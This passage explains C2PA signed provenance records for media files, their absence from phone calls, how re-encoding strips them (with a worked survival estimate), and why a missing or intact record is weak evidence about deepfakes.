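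Signed provenance records help confirm that files are genuine. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can attach a record of a file's origin and edits, signed with a cryptographic key. Software can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has since changed the signed content. Ordinary phone calls don't carry these records, so they can't help an employee who hears a cloned voice on a call.

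The record can also disappear, for instance when a platform re-encodes the file or someone captures it from a screen. Jia and colleagues propose measuring its durability, the chance that a readable record remains readable after typical processing. If files pass through three platforms that each preserve 90% of records, and the losses are independent, about 73% of records survive. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a fake, especially while many genuine recordings never had one. An intact record can also mislead a careless viewer. If someone films a screen playing a deepfake with a camera that signs its recordings, the new video will carry a valid record.
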